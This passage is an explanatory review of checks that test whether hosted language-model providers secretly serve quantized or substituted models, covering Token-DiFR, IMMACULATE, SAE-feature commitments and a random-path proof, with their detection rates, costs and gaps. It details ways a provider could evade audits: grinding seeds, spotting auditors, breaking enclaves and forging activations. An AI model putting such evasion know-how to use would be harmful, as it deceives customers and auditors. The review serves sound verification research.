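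AUC can be misleading, as the wrong-temperature test shows. With 10,000 tokens from Qwen3-30B-A3B at temperature 1.1, Token-DiFR had an AUC of 0.77 but caught essentially nothing at any threshold with f below 1%.

Karvonen and colleagues also report the area under only the part of the curve where f is below 1%, rescaled so that guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. If s is the rescaled area, the average detection rate over that range is 0.995(2s − 1) + 0.005. Since d never falls as f rises, d at f = 1% is at least this average. For 4-bit weights at 300 tokens, s is 0.9768, so d is at least 95%. The other rows, all for Qwen3-30B-A3B, use the same conversion.

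| Check | What the provider changed | Tokens | AUC | d at f = 1% (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 100 | 0.978 | 59% |
| Token-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 300 | 0.999 | 95% |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 300 | 0.922 | 18% |
| Token-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 3,000 | 0.998 | 86% |
| Token-DiFR | Temperature 1.1 | 10,000 | 0.769 | 0% |
| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 1 | 0.991 | 33% |
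| Activation-DiFR | 4-bit weights | 2 | 0.9997 | 97% |
| Activation-DiFR | 8-bit cache | 8 | 0.998 | 86% |

An auditor can use these rates to work out how many 300-token answers to check. Suppose the provider uses 4-bit weights on a fraction α = 10% of queries, and the auditor wants to limit false accusations and missed cheating to 5% each. With d = 95% and f = 1%, about 60 answers are enough. At α = 1%, the auditor needs about 1,800, because most flags are then false alarms. If false alarms were negligible, about 320 would be enough. For an 8-bit cache, where d is only 18%, the auditor needs nearly 700 answers even at α = 10%.

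A lower f would help, but d cannot be estimated at f = 10⁻⁵ because the test data contain only a few thousand separate groups of 300 honest tokens, too few to measure such a rare event.

The conversion also assumes that the tokens of one answer behave like tokens drawn at random. Karvonen and colleagues drew each group of tokens from across all the answers of a run, but the tokens of a single answer share a subject and a style, so d for one answer could differ from the table. Pooling tokens from many customers' answers can also dilute the evidence of cheating. If the provider cheats on a tenth of the answers, the average margin rises by only a tenth as much as in the experiments, where every answer in a dishonest run was dishonest. Scoring each answer separately avoids this dilution.

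### When only a few tokens are wrong

A provider might change one word of an answer, such as the name of a recommended product, and otherwise run the model honestly. The model then continues from the altered text, so every later token passes the check. TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR don't detect the change, because the provider's activations for the altered text are genuine. Token-DiFR gives the altered token a positive margin, but averaging over a 300-token answer divides that margin by 300.

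Looking for the single largest margin works better, though honest runs also produce outliers. With Llama 3.1 8B, about one honest token in 10,000 had a margin of around 1.8 or more, so about 3% of honest 300-token answers contain one. Rounding can also cause false alarms when the serving program samples from a shortlist of likely tokens, as is common, because it can push a borderline token on or off the list. Four or five honest tokens in 10,000 were missing from the auditor's shortlist. About one honest 300-token answer in eight would contain such a token, so the auditor can't treat one missing token as proof of tampering.

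Repeated alterations are easier to catch than a single one. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that, on 1% of tokens, ignored the model's scores and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average margin detected both versions of the bug with moderate numbers of tokens. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it did not detect the top-2 version. They then scored only the most extreme 0.01% of margins, and with 10,000 tokens the new score separated buggy from honest runs perfectly, even with f limited to 1%. A sample of that size contains about 100 corrupted draws, compared with one in an answer with a single altered word.

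### Testing five commercial hosts

In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried Token-DiFR on five companies that sell access to Llama 3.1 8B. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which removes the need for a seed, and collected about 500,000 tokens per company. For comparison, they ran the model themselves with 16-bit weights, 8-bit weights, an 8-bit cache and 4-bit weights.

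Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit version and the version with an 8-bit cache, close to what it advertised. Silicon Flow advertised the 8-bit version and scored near it. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older Llama chat format with older built-in instructions. This probably explains much of their divergence, but Karvonen and colleagues did not separate its effect from those of other causes.

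The score thus measures how far a host departs from the auditor's setup, and the auditor still has to find out why.

### What the auditor needs from the provider

The Llama hosts show that the auditor must know the model's exact input, including any instructions the provider added to the customer's prompt. Token-DiFR also requires the seed, the temperature, the rule for shortlisting tokens, and the exact procedure that turns the seed into noise. Some programs sample without adding noise to the logits. Karvonen and colleagues give a separate score for one such method, and they urge hosts to adopt a common sampling method.

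Small details can spoil the comparison. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes one in Ollama, a program for running models. When the shortlist contains a single token, Ollama takes it without drawing a random number. If the auditor's program draws one anyway, the noise will not match from then on. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, an honest run of Llama 3.1 8B with the wrong seed matched only 76% of the auditor's tokens, so an auditor could mistake this difference for serious cheating. vLLM does not have this problem.

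Speculative decoding is harder to handle. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, accepting some and replacing others. Done properly, this makes generation two to three times faster without changing the output probabilities. But each token may be an accepted proposal, a replacement, or an extra draw made after the large model accepted every proposal, and each case uses the random numbers differently. Karvonen and colleagues sketch a check in which the provider records each token's case and the auditor runs both models over the text. They did not test it, and each variant of speculative decoding would need its own version of the check.

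Other features, such as an 8-bit cache or the choice of serving program, raise the question of what counts as honest. Some customers might accept the saving from an 8-bit cache and others might not. Karvonen and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B honestly with Hugging Face's software and got an average margin of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the 4-bit version under vLLM, leaving aside tokens outside the shortlist. They excluded the Hugging Face runs from their main results for this model. An auditor using the same cut-off would probably accuse an honest host that ran that software. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the auditor decide in advance how much deviation to tolerate, for example by measuring how far an 8-bit cache makes its own reference copy deviate and flagging only hosts that deviate more.

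The auditor also has to read the conversation it checks. This was harmless in Prime Intellect's runs because the company had chosen the problems itself. But a host's customers may send medical questions or company secrets, and at 3,000 audits a day, an outside auditor would read over a million of their conversations a year. The host would also have to keep each prompt and seed until the auditor had drawn its sample, which conflicts with any promise to delete them at once. Customers who have the hardware can avoid sharing their conversations with an auditor by checking their own answers. The auditor can also send its own queries while posing as a customer, as Guo and colleagues propose, so that it never reads anyone else's prompts.

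## Auditing a model whose weights are secret with IMMACULATE

An auditor can use TOPLOC or Token-DiFR only if it can run the model itself. When the weights are secret, only the provider can do that, so the provider has to recheck its own answers and give the auditor some reason to believe the result. In IMMACULATE (Guo et al.), the provider saves a small record of every answer it serves. It later proves facts about the few answers the auditor picks, without revealing the weights.

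### Recording every answer and proving a few

Before the service opens, the provider publishes a digest of its full-precision (32-bit, FP32) model, which fixes that model as the reference. The service normally runs in BF16, a 16-bit format, so even honest answers deviate slightly from the reference, though less than cheated answers do.

While answering a customer, the provider records the logits at every point where the program makes a discrete choice, such as which token comes next or, in a mixture-of-experts model, which parts of the model process a token. The provider hashes these records with the sampling seed and sends the customer the digest along with the text and token count. Guo and colleagues estimate that even the largest open models need only about 1 KB per token, partly because the provider can save a list of the top candidates at each choice instead of a score for every candidate.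 At 500 tokens per answer, a million answers would leave about 500 GB of records, which the provider may delete after a set period if nobody asks for them.

Once the auditor, posing as a customer, has the answer and the digest, it reveals itself and demands a proof. To produce one, the provider runs a fixed checking program on the saved records, the seed and the full-precision model:

1. The program checks the records and the model against their digests.
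2. It runs the full-precision model on the customer's prompt but makes it follow the recorded choices, so that one different token cannot send the two runs down different paths.
3. At each choice, it measures the distance between the recorded logits and the full-precision ones.
4. It checks that the choices follow from the recorded logits and the seed, and that they give exactly the text and token count the customer received.

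The auditor receives the distances and evidence that this program produced them, but not the logits or the weights.

The fourth step closes the gap in TOPLOC because some of a small model's tokens will not follow from the advertised model's logits and the seed. The provider would have to alter the records at those tokens, and the alterations would produce large distances. However, the provider draws the seed itself in the published pseudo-code, so it could still search for a seed that suits a very short answer.

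The fourth step also deals with overstated token counts. A provider cannot bill for more tokens than it recorded, and if it pads the records with dummy steps, those steps must also pass the distance test. Guo and colleagues prove that such padding is a special case of serving a different model, so they ran no experiment on it. However, their program starts from the customer's prompt, and most commercial services add their own instructions. A provider would have to include those instructions in its commitment, or its honest answers would look like cheating.

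Once the auditor reveals itself, the provider knows which account it used and can serve that account honestly from then on. The auditor therefore has to use fresh accounts, or collect a batch of answers and reveal itself only at the end, before the provider is allowed to delete the records. It must also count a missing proof as a failure, because otherwise a provider could avoid detection by discarding the records of the answers on which it cheated.

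### The logit distance distribution

To compare two sets of logits, the program can convert each into probabilities and compute the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. In the "The sky is" example, the logits 4.0, 3.2 and 1.0 give "blue" 66.7%, "grey" 30.0% and "green" 3.3%. If the provider's cheaper copy had logits of 3.7, 3.4 and 1.0, the probabilities would be 55.3%, 41.0% and 3.7%. The differences are 11.4, 11.0 and 0.4 percentage points, so the distance is 0.114.

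The distances of all tokens form the logit distance distribution. Most distances are tiny and come from rounding errors. Lower precision spreads them out, and a different model shifts them upward. Guo and colleagues found that the clearest signal is the share of tokens with an unusually large distance. For LLaMA3-70B, 0.017% of tokens in honest BF16 answers had a distance above 0.1, compared with 1.7% when the provider used FP8, an 8-bit format, and 11% when it served the much smaller LLaMA3-8B. Across the four models they tested, FP8 increased this share by a factor of 28 to about 240.

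The auditor counts a token as suspicious if its distance exceeds a threshold t₁, and flags the answer if the share of suspicious tokens exceeds a second threshold t₂. With t₁ = 0.1, a 300-token answer from LLaMA3-70B would contain on average 0.05 suspicious tokens if the provider was honest, 5 if it used FP8 and 33 if it served the smaller model.

Despite these averages, the test is set to miss most FP8 answers, because a very low false-positive rate f requires a strict t₂. The auditor chooses the thresholds from a calibration run, in which the provider runs its normal service and an FP8 copy on a fixed set of questions. For each possible t₁, the auditor finds the largest t₂ that still flags 5% of the FP8 answers, then keeps the pair with the lowest estimated f.

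Loosening it raises f much more than the detection rate d. For Qwen3-32B, aiming for 7% of the calibration answers instead of 2% raised d about twelvefold, from 0.44% to 5.1%, but raised the estimated f about 3,000-fold, from 2 in 100 million to 6 in 100,000.

The calibration also relies on the provider to supply a sample of its own honest behaviour. If the provider made its "honest" service noisier than necessary, the auditor would set looser thresholds. Guo and colleagues put the calibration runs inside protected hardware. This helps only if that hardware runs the same version of the model, with the same rounding, that customers get.

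### Detection rates

Guo and colleagues tested two dense models, LLaMA3-70B and Qwen3-32B, and two mixture-of-experts models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They drew 500 questions each from GSM8K (school mathematics), TriviaQA (factual questions) and WebQuestions (questions people typed into a search engine), and set some aside for calibration. Honest runs used BF16, while dishonest runs used FP8 or, for the dense models, a smaller model from the same family. The table shows the share of dishonest answers that the rule flagged.

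| Advertised model | What the provider served | GSM8K | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | FP8 copy | 9.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| LLaMA3-70B | LLaMA3-8B | 42% | 95% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | FP8 copy | 1.3% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | FP8 copy | 2.0% | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | FP8 copy | 10.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |

The lowest figure, 1.3%, rests on very little data. If calibration used 200 of the 500 questions from each source, 300 remained, and 1.3% of those is four answers. That count is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 3.4%.

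The false-positive rate is even less certain, because one in 100,000 is the extrapolation described earlier. The few thousand honest answers that Guo and colleagues tested show, alone, only that f is below about one in 1,000. Their honest runs all used the same type of GPU, so they do not show how f would change on other hardware.

### From flags to an accusation

Guo and colleagues designed their daily alarm, which goes off at four flags in 3,000 audits, for providers that cheat on at least 10% of queries. It can also catch providers that substitute a smaller model on far fewer queries. At the table's lowest detection rate for substitution, d = 42%, a provider that sends only 0.1% of its queries to the smaller model has about a 72% chance of setting off the alarm within a month.

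FP8 is much harder to catch. At d = 1.3%, the daily chance of an alarm falls from about 0.55 when the cheating share α is 10% to about 0.0007 when α is 1%, or 0.001 including false alarms. At the 1% share, the provider would usually go years without a daily alarm. The monthly alarm at nine flags, calculated earlier, catches this case.

The pooled alarm depends more on the extrapolated f, though. If the true rate were one in 10,000, an honest provider would average nine flags a month, and the auditor would accuse it in about 54% of months using the pooled alarm, compared with fewer than 1% using the daily alarm. Showing with 95% confidence that f is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 honest answers without a flag, or a hundred days of audits at 3,000 a day.

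How well pooling works also depends on d. If the true d for Qwen3-32B were 0.4%, at the bottom of the plausible range, the monthly alarm would catch a provider with α = 1% only 4% of the time. Pooling flags over a year would still expose that provider, which would get about 55 flags compared with 11 for an honest one.

A provider might try to lower d by inventing records. Guo and colleagues argue that this is pointless for a provider that wants to save money, because if it could compute logits closer to the full-precision ones at low cost, it might as well serve the model that produced them. The argument does not limit how good a low-cost approximation can become. For instance, a provider that knew the thresholds could run FP8 on only part of each answer, which would save less but trigger fewer flags.

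The argument also leaves out providers with other motives, since Guo and colleagues exclude any attack that costs more than honest service. A provider that changes one word of a long answer creates one large distance. But about 5% of honest 300-token answers from LLaMA3-70B also contain a token with a distance above 0.1, so a rule with a tiny f cannot flag an answer for a single such token.

### What the proof rests on

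The evidence that the checking program ran can be a zero-knowledge proof or a signed report from an enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The prototype uses an enclave and runs the model in FP32 inside Intel TDX, which seals off a whole virtual machine on an ordinary server processor. In FP32, the weights of LLaMA3-70B take up about 280 GB.

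The provider's normal service runs outside the enclave, and recording and committing reduced its throughput by only 0.3% for the dense models and 0.9% to 1.0% for the mixture-of-experts models. Producing a proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the answer on a GPU, so proving a ten-second answer takes between 1 and 2.5 hours. Guo and colleagues consider this negligible for a service with billions of requests a day, though it would be a greater burden for a small host. The alternative they consider, running all inference inside GPU enclaves, would slow the service by about 20% and work only on certain Nvidia chips.

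An auditor who accepts the enclave's report no longer has to take the provider's word about the model, but has to trust that Intel built the trusted parts of TDX correctly and that nobody has broken into them. According to *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), those parts include the processor, the programs that load the TDX software and the TDX module that manages the sealed machines. A separate enclave signs the reports that outsiders check.

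The provider is in a good position to attack the enclave. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which an attacker inserts a device between a server's memory modules and their slots. Both exploit the fact that current enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail can extract a key that TDX uses to certify its reports. An attacker with such a key could vouch for a program that never ran. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, but here the provider being audited owns the data centre. The provider could run the proofs on another company's servers, but that company might then break the enclave and steal the weights.

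Jin and colleagues also rely on an enclave at the provider, and they treat attacks on it as out of scope. The enclave recomputes one block of layers at a time, so it never has to hold the whole model. It compares each block's output with the saved one and accepts small differences. In BF16, rounding errors were so large that an attacker could hide changes within the tolerance. Running the check in FP32 shrank the errors by three to four orders of magnitude, but hosts normally serve in 16 bits or fewer.

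*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) replaces the enclave with a cryptographic proof. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden instructions and sampling rule, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of the computation stay within a tolerance for rounding. Users don't have to trust a hardware maker, but at the default settings a provider can skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, a proof took about 103 times as long as the answer, so Song expects providers to prove at most 1% of their answers.

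Even a flawless proof shows only that an answer came from the model with the published digest, and outsiders cannot check which model that is if its weights are secret. *Attestable Audit* (2026) partly addresses this by having an enclave with a GPU run a benchmark on the secret weights and certify the score together with their digest. A customer would then know the score of the model behind the digest, but not whether it is the model the provider advertises. The provider would need a new certificate after each model update.

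### Committing to interpretable features

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) proposes a lighter check that needs neither an enclave nor a cryptographic proof of the computation. The check uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features that researchers can often interpret. Most features are zero for any given token. For each token, the provider saves the 32 strongest features at one published layer. It builds a Merkle tree over them and sends the root with the answer.

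The auditor then asks to see the features at a few random positions and scores them against a library of reference features for 96 published test prompts. If the score exceeds a threshold, the auditor concludes that the provider served another model. The provider commits after it receives the customer's prompt but before it learns which positions the auditor will request.

This order matters because of a loophole in SVIP, an earlier scheme in which the auditor asks for evidence about the activations only after the provider has answered. A dishonest provider can serve the customer with a cheaper model and run the advertised one only when the auditor asks. Liu tried eleven substitutes that all passed a check of this kind, but the test caught every one when the provider had to commit first.

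The test caught all 17 ways of cheating that Liu tried. The most successful was a small model fine-tuned with full access to the reference library, which scored 4.19, still above the threshold of 1.509. A provider that made up the features without running any model could score no lower than 44. Committing added at most 2.1% to the running time when the GPU processed 32 requests together, but 18.5% when it processed one at a time.

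The false-positive rate f is uncertain. Liu set the threshold at the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of them could exceed it, and the data are consistent with an f of up to 2.6%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber the correct flags for a provider that cheats rarely. The tests used models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, and every dishonest provider ran a different or altered model, so the tests did not cover quantization.

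The commitment also does not prove that the features came from the model that wrote the answer, a gap this scheme shares with TOPLOC. Liu measured the cost of exploiting the gap at 97% of the cost of honest service, which would leave almost nothing to gain, but tested only one setup with a single GPU. Karvonen and colleagues' estimate for TOPLOC would put the cost much lower.

If the auditor has to send the reference library's published test prompts to get a meaningful score, the provider can recognise them and serve them honestly, and committing early would not prevent this. A library of secret prompts would be safer. For a closed model, the maker would also have to train a sparse autoencoder and publish reference features, which would reveal something about how the model works internally. All the models Liu tested have public weights and autoencoders.

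## Checking a few values inside the model with the random-path test

In TOPLOC, IMMACULATE and Liu's feature traces, the provider commits to one part of the computation, such as the last layer's activations or the logits. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to every internal value of a run and then reveals a few values that the auditor picks at random. The auditor needs neither a copy of the weights nor a GPU. Some of the researchers work at Offchain Labs, a blockchain company, and the others at the City University of New York.

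### Following one path back to the prompt

A unit is one position in a layer's list of activations. In the simplest networks, the model computes a unit's activation by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adding up the products, and applying a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero.

The test starts from a Merkle root over the advertised model's weights. Anchuri and colleagues assume that somebody has computed this root correctly and published it. When a query arrives, the provider runs the model, keeps every activation, and returns the answer with a Merkle root over the activations. The auditor then sends a random number that determines a path through the network.

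The path begins at a random output unit. The provider opens that unit's activation, all the activations that feed into it, and the weights on those connections. The auditor checks these values against the two roots, redoes the sum, and compares the result with the opened activation. The random number then determines which of the feeding units the auditor checks next. The auditor repeats this one layer at a time until it reaches the input, which it knows because it is the prompt. It accepts the run only if every check passes.

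A network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs is enough to show what a path can detect. The inputs are x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, and no sum is negative, so the simple function leaves every sum unchanged. A dishonest provider replaces the second hidden value, 4, with 6 and computes the outputs correctly from there.

| Unit | Rule | Honest run | Altered run |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 3 | 3 |
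| h₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ | 4 | 6 |
| o₁ | 3h₁ − h₂ | 5 | 3 |
| o₂ | 2h₂ − 2h₁ | 2 | 6 |

If the model's answer is the larger output, this one change switches it from the first output to the second. Suppose the path runs from o₁ to h₁. The auditor computes 3 × 3 − 6 = 3, which matches the opened o₁, and then 1 + 2 = 3, which matches h₁, so it accepts the run. If the path runs from o₁ to h₂ instead, the first check passes again, but the second gives 2 × 1 + 2 = 4, which does not match the opened 6, so the auditor catches the provider. Starting at o₂ doesn't change the chance of detection, because o₂ also follows correctly from the false h₂. The path goes to h₂ half the time, so the chance of detection is one half.

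Checking one unit picked at random from the whole network would save effort, but in the example it would catch the provider only one time in four, and it has worse problems in a real model. Two models that give different answers often compute nearly the same things in their early layers. HackQuest's *A verifiable-inference marketplace for the agent economy, on Arbitrum*, which describes a project built on the test, points out that a check landing there can pass even when the output is wrong. A single check also does little to tie the activations to the customer's query, whereas a path always ends at the customer's prompt. With a single check, a provider could run the right model on a different prompt and commit to the activations it really computed, and only a check that landed in the first layer would detect this.

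### What the test guarantees against different providers

Anchuri and colleagues prove a result only for a provider that runs another model and commits to that model's real activations, a case they call other-model soundness. The proof needs two conditions. The first, trace separation, is that whenever the two models' outputs differ by more than a set amount, their activations also differ by more than a set amount, except with a small probability ε₁. The second is that a random path detects activations that differ by that much, except with a small probability ε₂. The chance that a query gets an output that differs by more than the set amount and still passes is then at most ε₁ + ε₂, which would be 6% with the example values of 1% and 5% from their calibration procedure.

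The proof is short, and its conditions are the main difficulty. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem guarantees trace separation in real networks, so they measured it for a few models. The result also does not cover queries where the substitute's output is nearly the same as the advertised model's.

A provider could instead generate the answer with another model and then invent activations that seem to fit the advertised weights. Anchuri and colleagues examine security against this attack, called strong other-model soundness, only through experiments in which they tried to forge such activations.

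Full soundness would cover a provider that returns any answer with any activations. For a classifier with two possible answers, full soundness follows from the first result, since the only wrong answer is the other one. Anchuri and colleagues leave it open for language models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) also lists it as an open question.

The test also stops at the model's next-token probabilities and doesn't check sampling. Like TOPLOC, it therefore cannot show which model wrote the text, so an auditor would also need Token-DiFR or a similar check.

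### One altered unit in a wide layer

The chance of one half in the small example came from the width of the hidden layer. If a provider alters a single unit in a layer of N units and computes everything after it correctly, only one sum in the run is wrong, and a random path goes through that unit with probability 1/N. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 units per token between its blocks, so one path would catch such a change about 0.024% of the time. The chance is even lower for a long answer, because each token has its own activations and the path may miss the altered token.

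With m independent paths, the chance rises to 1 − (1 − 1/N)^m. For N = 4,096, ten paths give 0.24% and a thousand give 22%. Reaching 95% takes about 12,300 paths, which would visit about 95% of the units in the layer and so redo nearly all of that token's computation.

Repeated cheating is easier to catch. If a provider altered one unit in every answer, 3,000 audits a day with one path each would have at best a 52% chance of catching it within one day and a 95% chance within about four days. If the provider altered only 1% of its answers, reaching 95% would take more than a year.

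This kind of cheating saves no money, but it would suit a provider that wants to change the content of an answer, and the random-path test gives little protection against that. *The agent economy has a verification problem*, a promotional article from the Arbitrum Foundation (Arbitrum is the blockchain system that Offchain Labs develops), claims that faking consistent values gets exponentially harder as a network grows. That may be true of a provider that has to invent a whole set of activations, but a single altered unit is less likely to be detected in a wider network.

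Checking larger pieces of the computation makes the auditor more likely to catch a fault. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks and has the provider commit to the activations at every boundary. The provider then proves the first chunk, the last chunk and three random ones from the other 161. A proof covers every unit in its chunk, so the auditor catches a single bad chunk among those 161 with probability 3/161, or 1.9%, and 160 independent audits of the same fault raise that to 95%. Proving the five chunks took 21 minutes.

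Lim and Yong also explain that better proofs would not remove the limit, because even a perfect proof of each chosen chunk cannot show an error in a chunk the auditor did not choose. An error-correcting code would spread one wrong value over many places where a sample could find it, but the committed activations contain no such code.

A provider must not be able to choose the path, even if it has to commit first. A common way to avoid a live exchange is to derive the random number from the commitment itself. Lim and Yong show that this fails when the sample is small, because a provider can make a false commitment, see which pieces it would have to open, and try again until the sample misses the false ones. On GPT-2, a small language model, each attempt against their scheme took 12.5 milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues leave a safe version without a live exchange as an open problem, so for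 now the auditor has to send a fresh random number after each answer it wants to check.

### Experiments on ResNet-18 and Llama-2-7B

For the first experiment, Anchuri and colleagues trained two copies of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. One learned to tell dogs from cats and the other to tell dogs from squirrels. They ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs and drew 50 random paths for each picture, or 176,100 in all.

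To measure how much the copies differ at a unit, the researchers passed each copy's activations from the previous layer through the advertised copy's weights and took the gap between the two results. The average gap along a path was never below 0.070. When they repeated the experiment with two copies trained to tell dogs from cats using different dog pictures, the smallest gap was 0.081.

They also compared the chat version of Llama-2-7B with the base model it was fine-tuned from, whose weights differ by only about 5% in relative terms. On 25 sequences, the average gap grew from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, which is consistent with checks in early layers revealing little. Twenty-five sequences are enough to show that the activations differ, but not to estimate how often the test would miss a substitution.

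The gaps are better evidence for the trace-separation condition than for the test itself, because the auditor never sees the honest activations and so can't measure the gaps. It can only check whether the opened values are consistent with one another. In the small network above, the honest o₁ is 5 and the altered one is 3, a gap of 2, but the auditor's check at o₁ passes. The gap at h₁ is 0, so the path from o₁ to h₁ has an average gap of 1, and the auditor still accepts it.

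This matters more for forgery, where the provider looks for wrong values that fit the advertised weights, than when the provider commits to another model's real activations, which rarely fit those weights. Anchuri and colleagues tried to forge activations for the Llama chat model, and the gap was never below 0.373 on about 3.5 million paths. In a separate test, they altered the model's own output and adjusted its activations to match, and the smallest gap was 0.031. They caution that these results cover specific attacks and that stronger ones may exist.

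Some of the forging tests used a three-layer toy network, and their results depended heavily on the tolerance. In one series, none of the forged records matched the honest values at every layer to within 0.0001, but about 12% did at a tolerance of 0.01 and 73% did at 0.1.

### Rounding and quantized copies

Anchuri and colleagues define the test to require that each opened activation equal the recomputed one exactly, and they assume that a model always produces the same activations for the same query. *Sable* (2026), which presents a cryptographic proof for language models, notes that this assumption does not hold for ordinary inference. Anchuri and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a tolerance of 0.0001.

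The suggested tolerance is very tight for the number formats that hosts use. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart in FP16, a common 16-bit format, and about 0.008 apart in BF16. If two honest machines round an activation in this range to neighbouring numbers, the difference is ten to eighty times the tolerance, and the auditor would accuse an honest provider. The risk grows along a path, which makes one check in every layer. If one honest activation in a thousand fell outside the tolerance, a path with 192 checks would flag about 17% of honest runs. Loosening the tolerance makes forgery easier. Anchuri and colleagues did not measure the false-positive rate f at any setting.

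An auditor could avoid the tolerance by making the arithmetic reproducible. Lim and Yong convert the model to a fixed-point version, which uses whole numbers and always rounds the same way. But the fixed-point version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only about 85% of the positions they tested. A proof about the converted model therefore does not show what a host running the original did. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that today's serving programs give bit-for-bit identical results if the verifier knows the key factors that affect rounding. An auditor using the random-path test could then require exact equality, but the provider would have to disclose those factors for every run.

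Serving a quantized copy of the advertised model is the most common way to save money, but the detection rate d for it is unknown. Anchuri and colleagues did not test a quantized copy. They argue that the test would catch one whose outputs differ enough from the original's, and Allen and colleagues name quantized copies among the substitutions that the method is meant to detect. But a good quantized copy gives nearly the same outputs on most queries, and the proof does not cover those queries. Anchuri and colleagues list quantized models as future work because a cheating provider could exploit their rounding errors.

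### Cost in time and data

Anchuri and colleagues timed the scheme for Llama-2-7B on a desktop computer with one consumer GPU. The provider took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to 192 tables of activations, each with 64 rows of 4,096 values, and another 0.007 milliseconds for each Merkle opening. The auditor verified a proof in 12.44 milliseconds. On the same model, zkLLM, which proves the whole run cryptographically, took 388 seconds to produce a proof.

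The random-path proof is about 3.4 MB, compared with 183 kB for zkLLM. One row of 4,096 activations from each of the 192 tables takes 3.1 MB at four bytes per value. Compression reduces this to 1.6 MB, and the Merkle hashes add about 0.1 MB. The auditor also needs the weights along the path, since it holds only their Merkle root, and Anchuri and colleagues estimate that this doubles the total. Sending 3.4 MB for a few hundred words of text is reasonable for an occasional audit but would be wasteful for every query.

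Storage is a bigger problem than time. Each token produces about 786,000 activations, or 1.6 MB at two bytes per value. Storing them for a million answers of 500 tokens would take nearly 800 TB, compared with about 500 GB for IMMACULATE's records. A host could not keep that much while an auditor decided, so the auditor would have to issue its challenge as soon as the answer arrived, while the activations were still in memory.

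The test also works poorly for secret models, because each path reveals a full row of weights in every layer it crosses. At 3,000 audits a day, an auditor would see about half the rows of a 4,096-unit layer in one day and over 99% in a week. Anchuri and colleagues suggest replacing the opened values with a zero-knowledge proof of the path alone, which should be much faster than proving the whole run, but they have not built it. For now, the random-path test suits customers of open models who lack the hardware to rerun them, provided the host cooperates.

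### Two providers that disagree

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a variant for two providers that give different outputs for the same query. Both know the model and commit to the list of all their activations in a fixed order. Each entry in the list also contains a hash of everything before it, so if the providers agree at one entry, they agree on all the earlier ones. A referee repeatedly halves the list until it finds the first activation where they differ. It then recomputes that activation from the values before it and accepts the provider whose activation is correct. For the 50 million activations in the timed run, this would take about 26 rounds.

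In the small network, an honest provider and the dishonest one would agree on x₁, x₂ and h₁ and disagree on h₂. The referee would compute 4 and reject the provider that committed to 6. The variant always finds a single altered unit, however wide the layer, as long as one of the two providers is honest. But someone has to pay for a second full run. Anchuri and colleagues give only a proof sketch and no experiment, and the proof assumes exact arithmetic. If two honest providers rounded one activation differently and ended up with different outputs, the referee would reject one of them.

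## Settling a dispute by exact recomputation in opML and Verde

The halving procedure that Anchuri and colleagues sketch for two disagreeing providers comes from cloud computing. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, studied a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to several servers. The client can find the correct answer as long as one server is honest, whereas a majority vote needs most of them to be. The method, refereed delegation, needs only a hash function, and the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length of the computation. Their prototype, Quin, handled ordinary Windows programs, and they tested it on live cloud servers. A journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), added a one-round protocol for a restricted class of highly parallel computations.

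Blockchain designers took up the idea because a blockchain can settle disputes without anyone controlling it, but has very little computing power. Many computers keep the ledger jointly, and each must rerun the programs stored on it, known as smart contracts. *opML* (Conway, So and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 tables of integers would use over 3 billion gas, Ethereum's unit for computing work, which is far more than one block allows. TrueBit, Arbitrum and Optimism therefore do the work elsewhere, post the results, and use the blockchain to settle disputes. Arbitrum and Optimism are rollups, which process large batches of payments and other transactions for Ethereum.

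### Ten rounds for 1,024 steps

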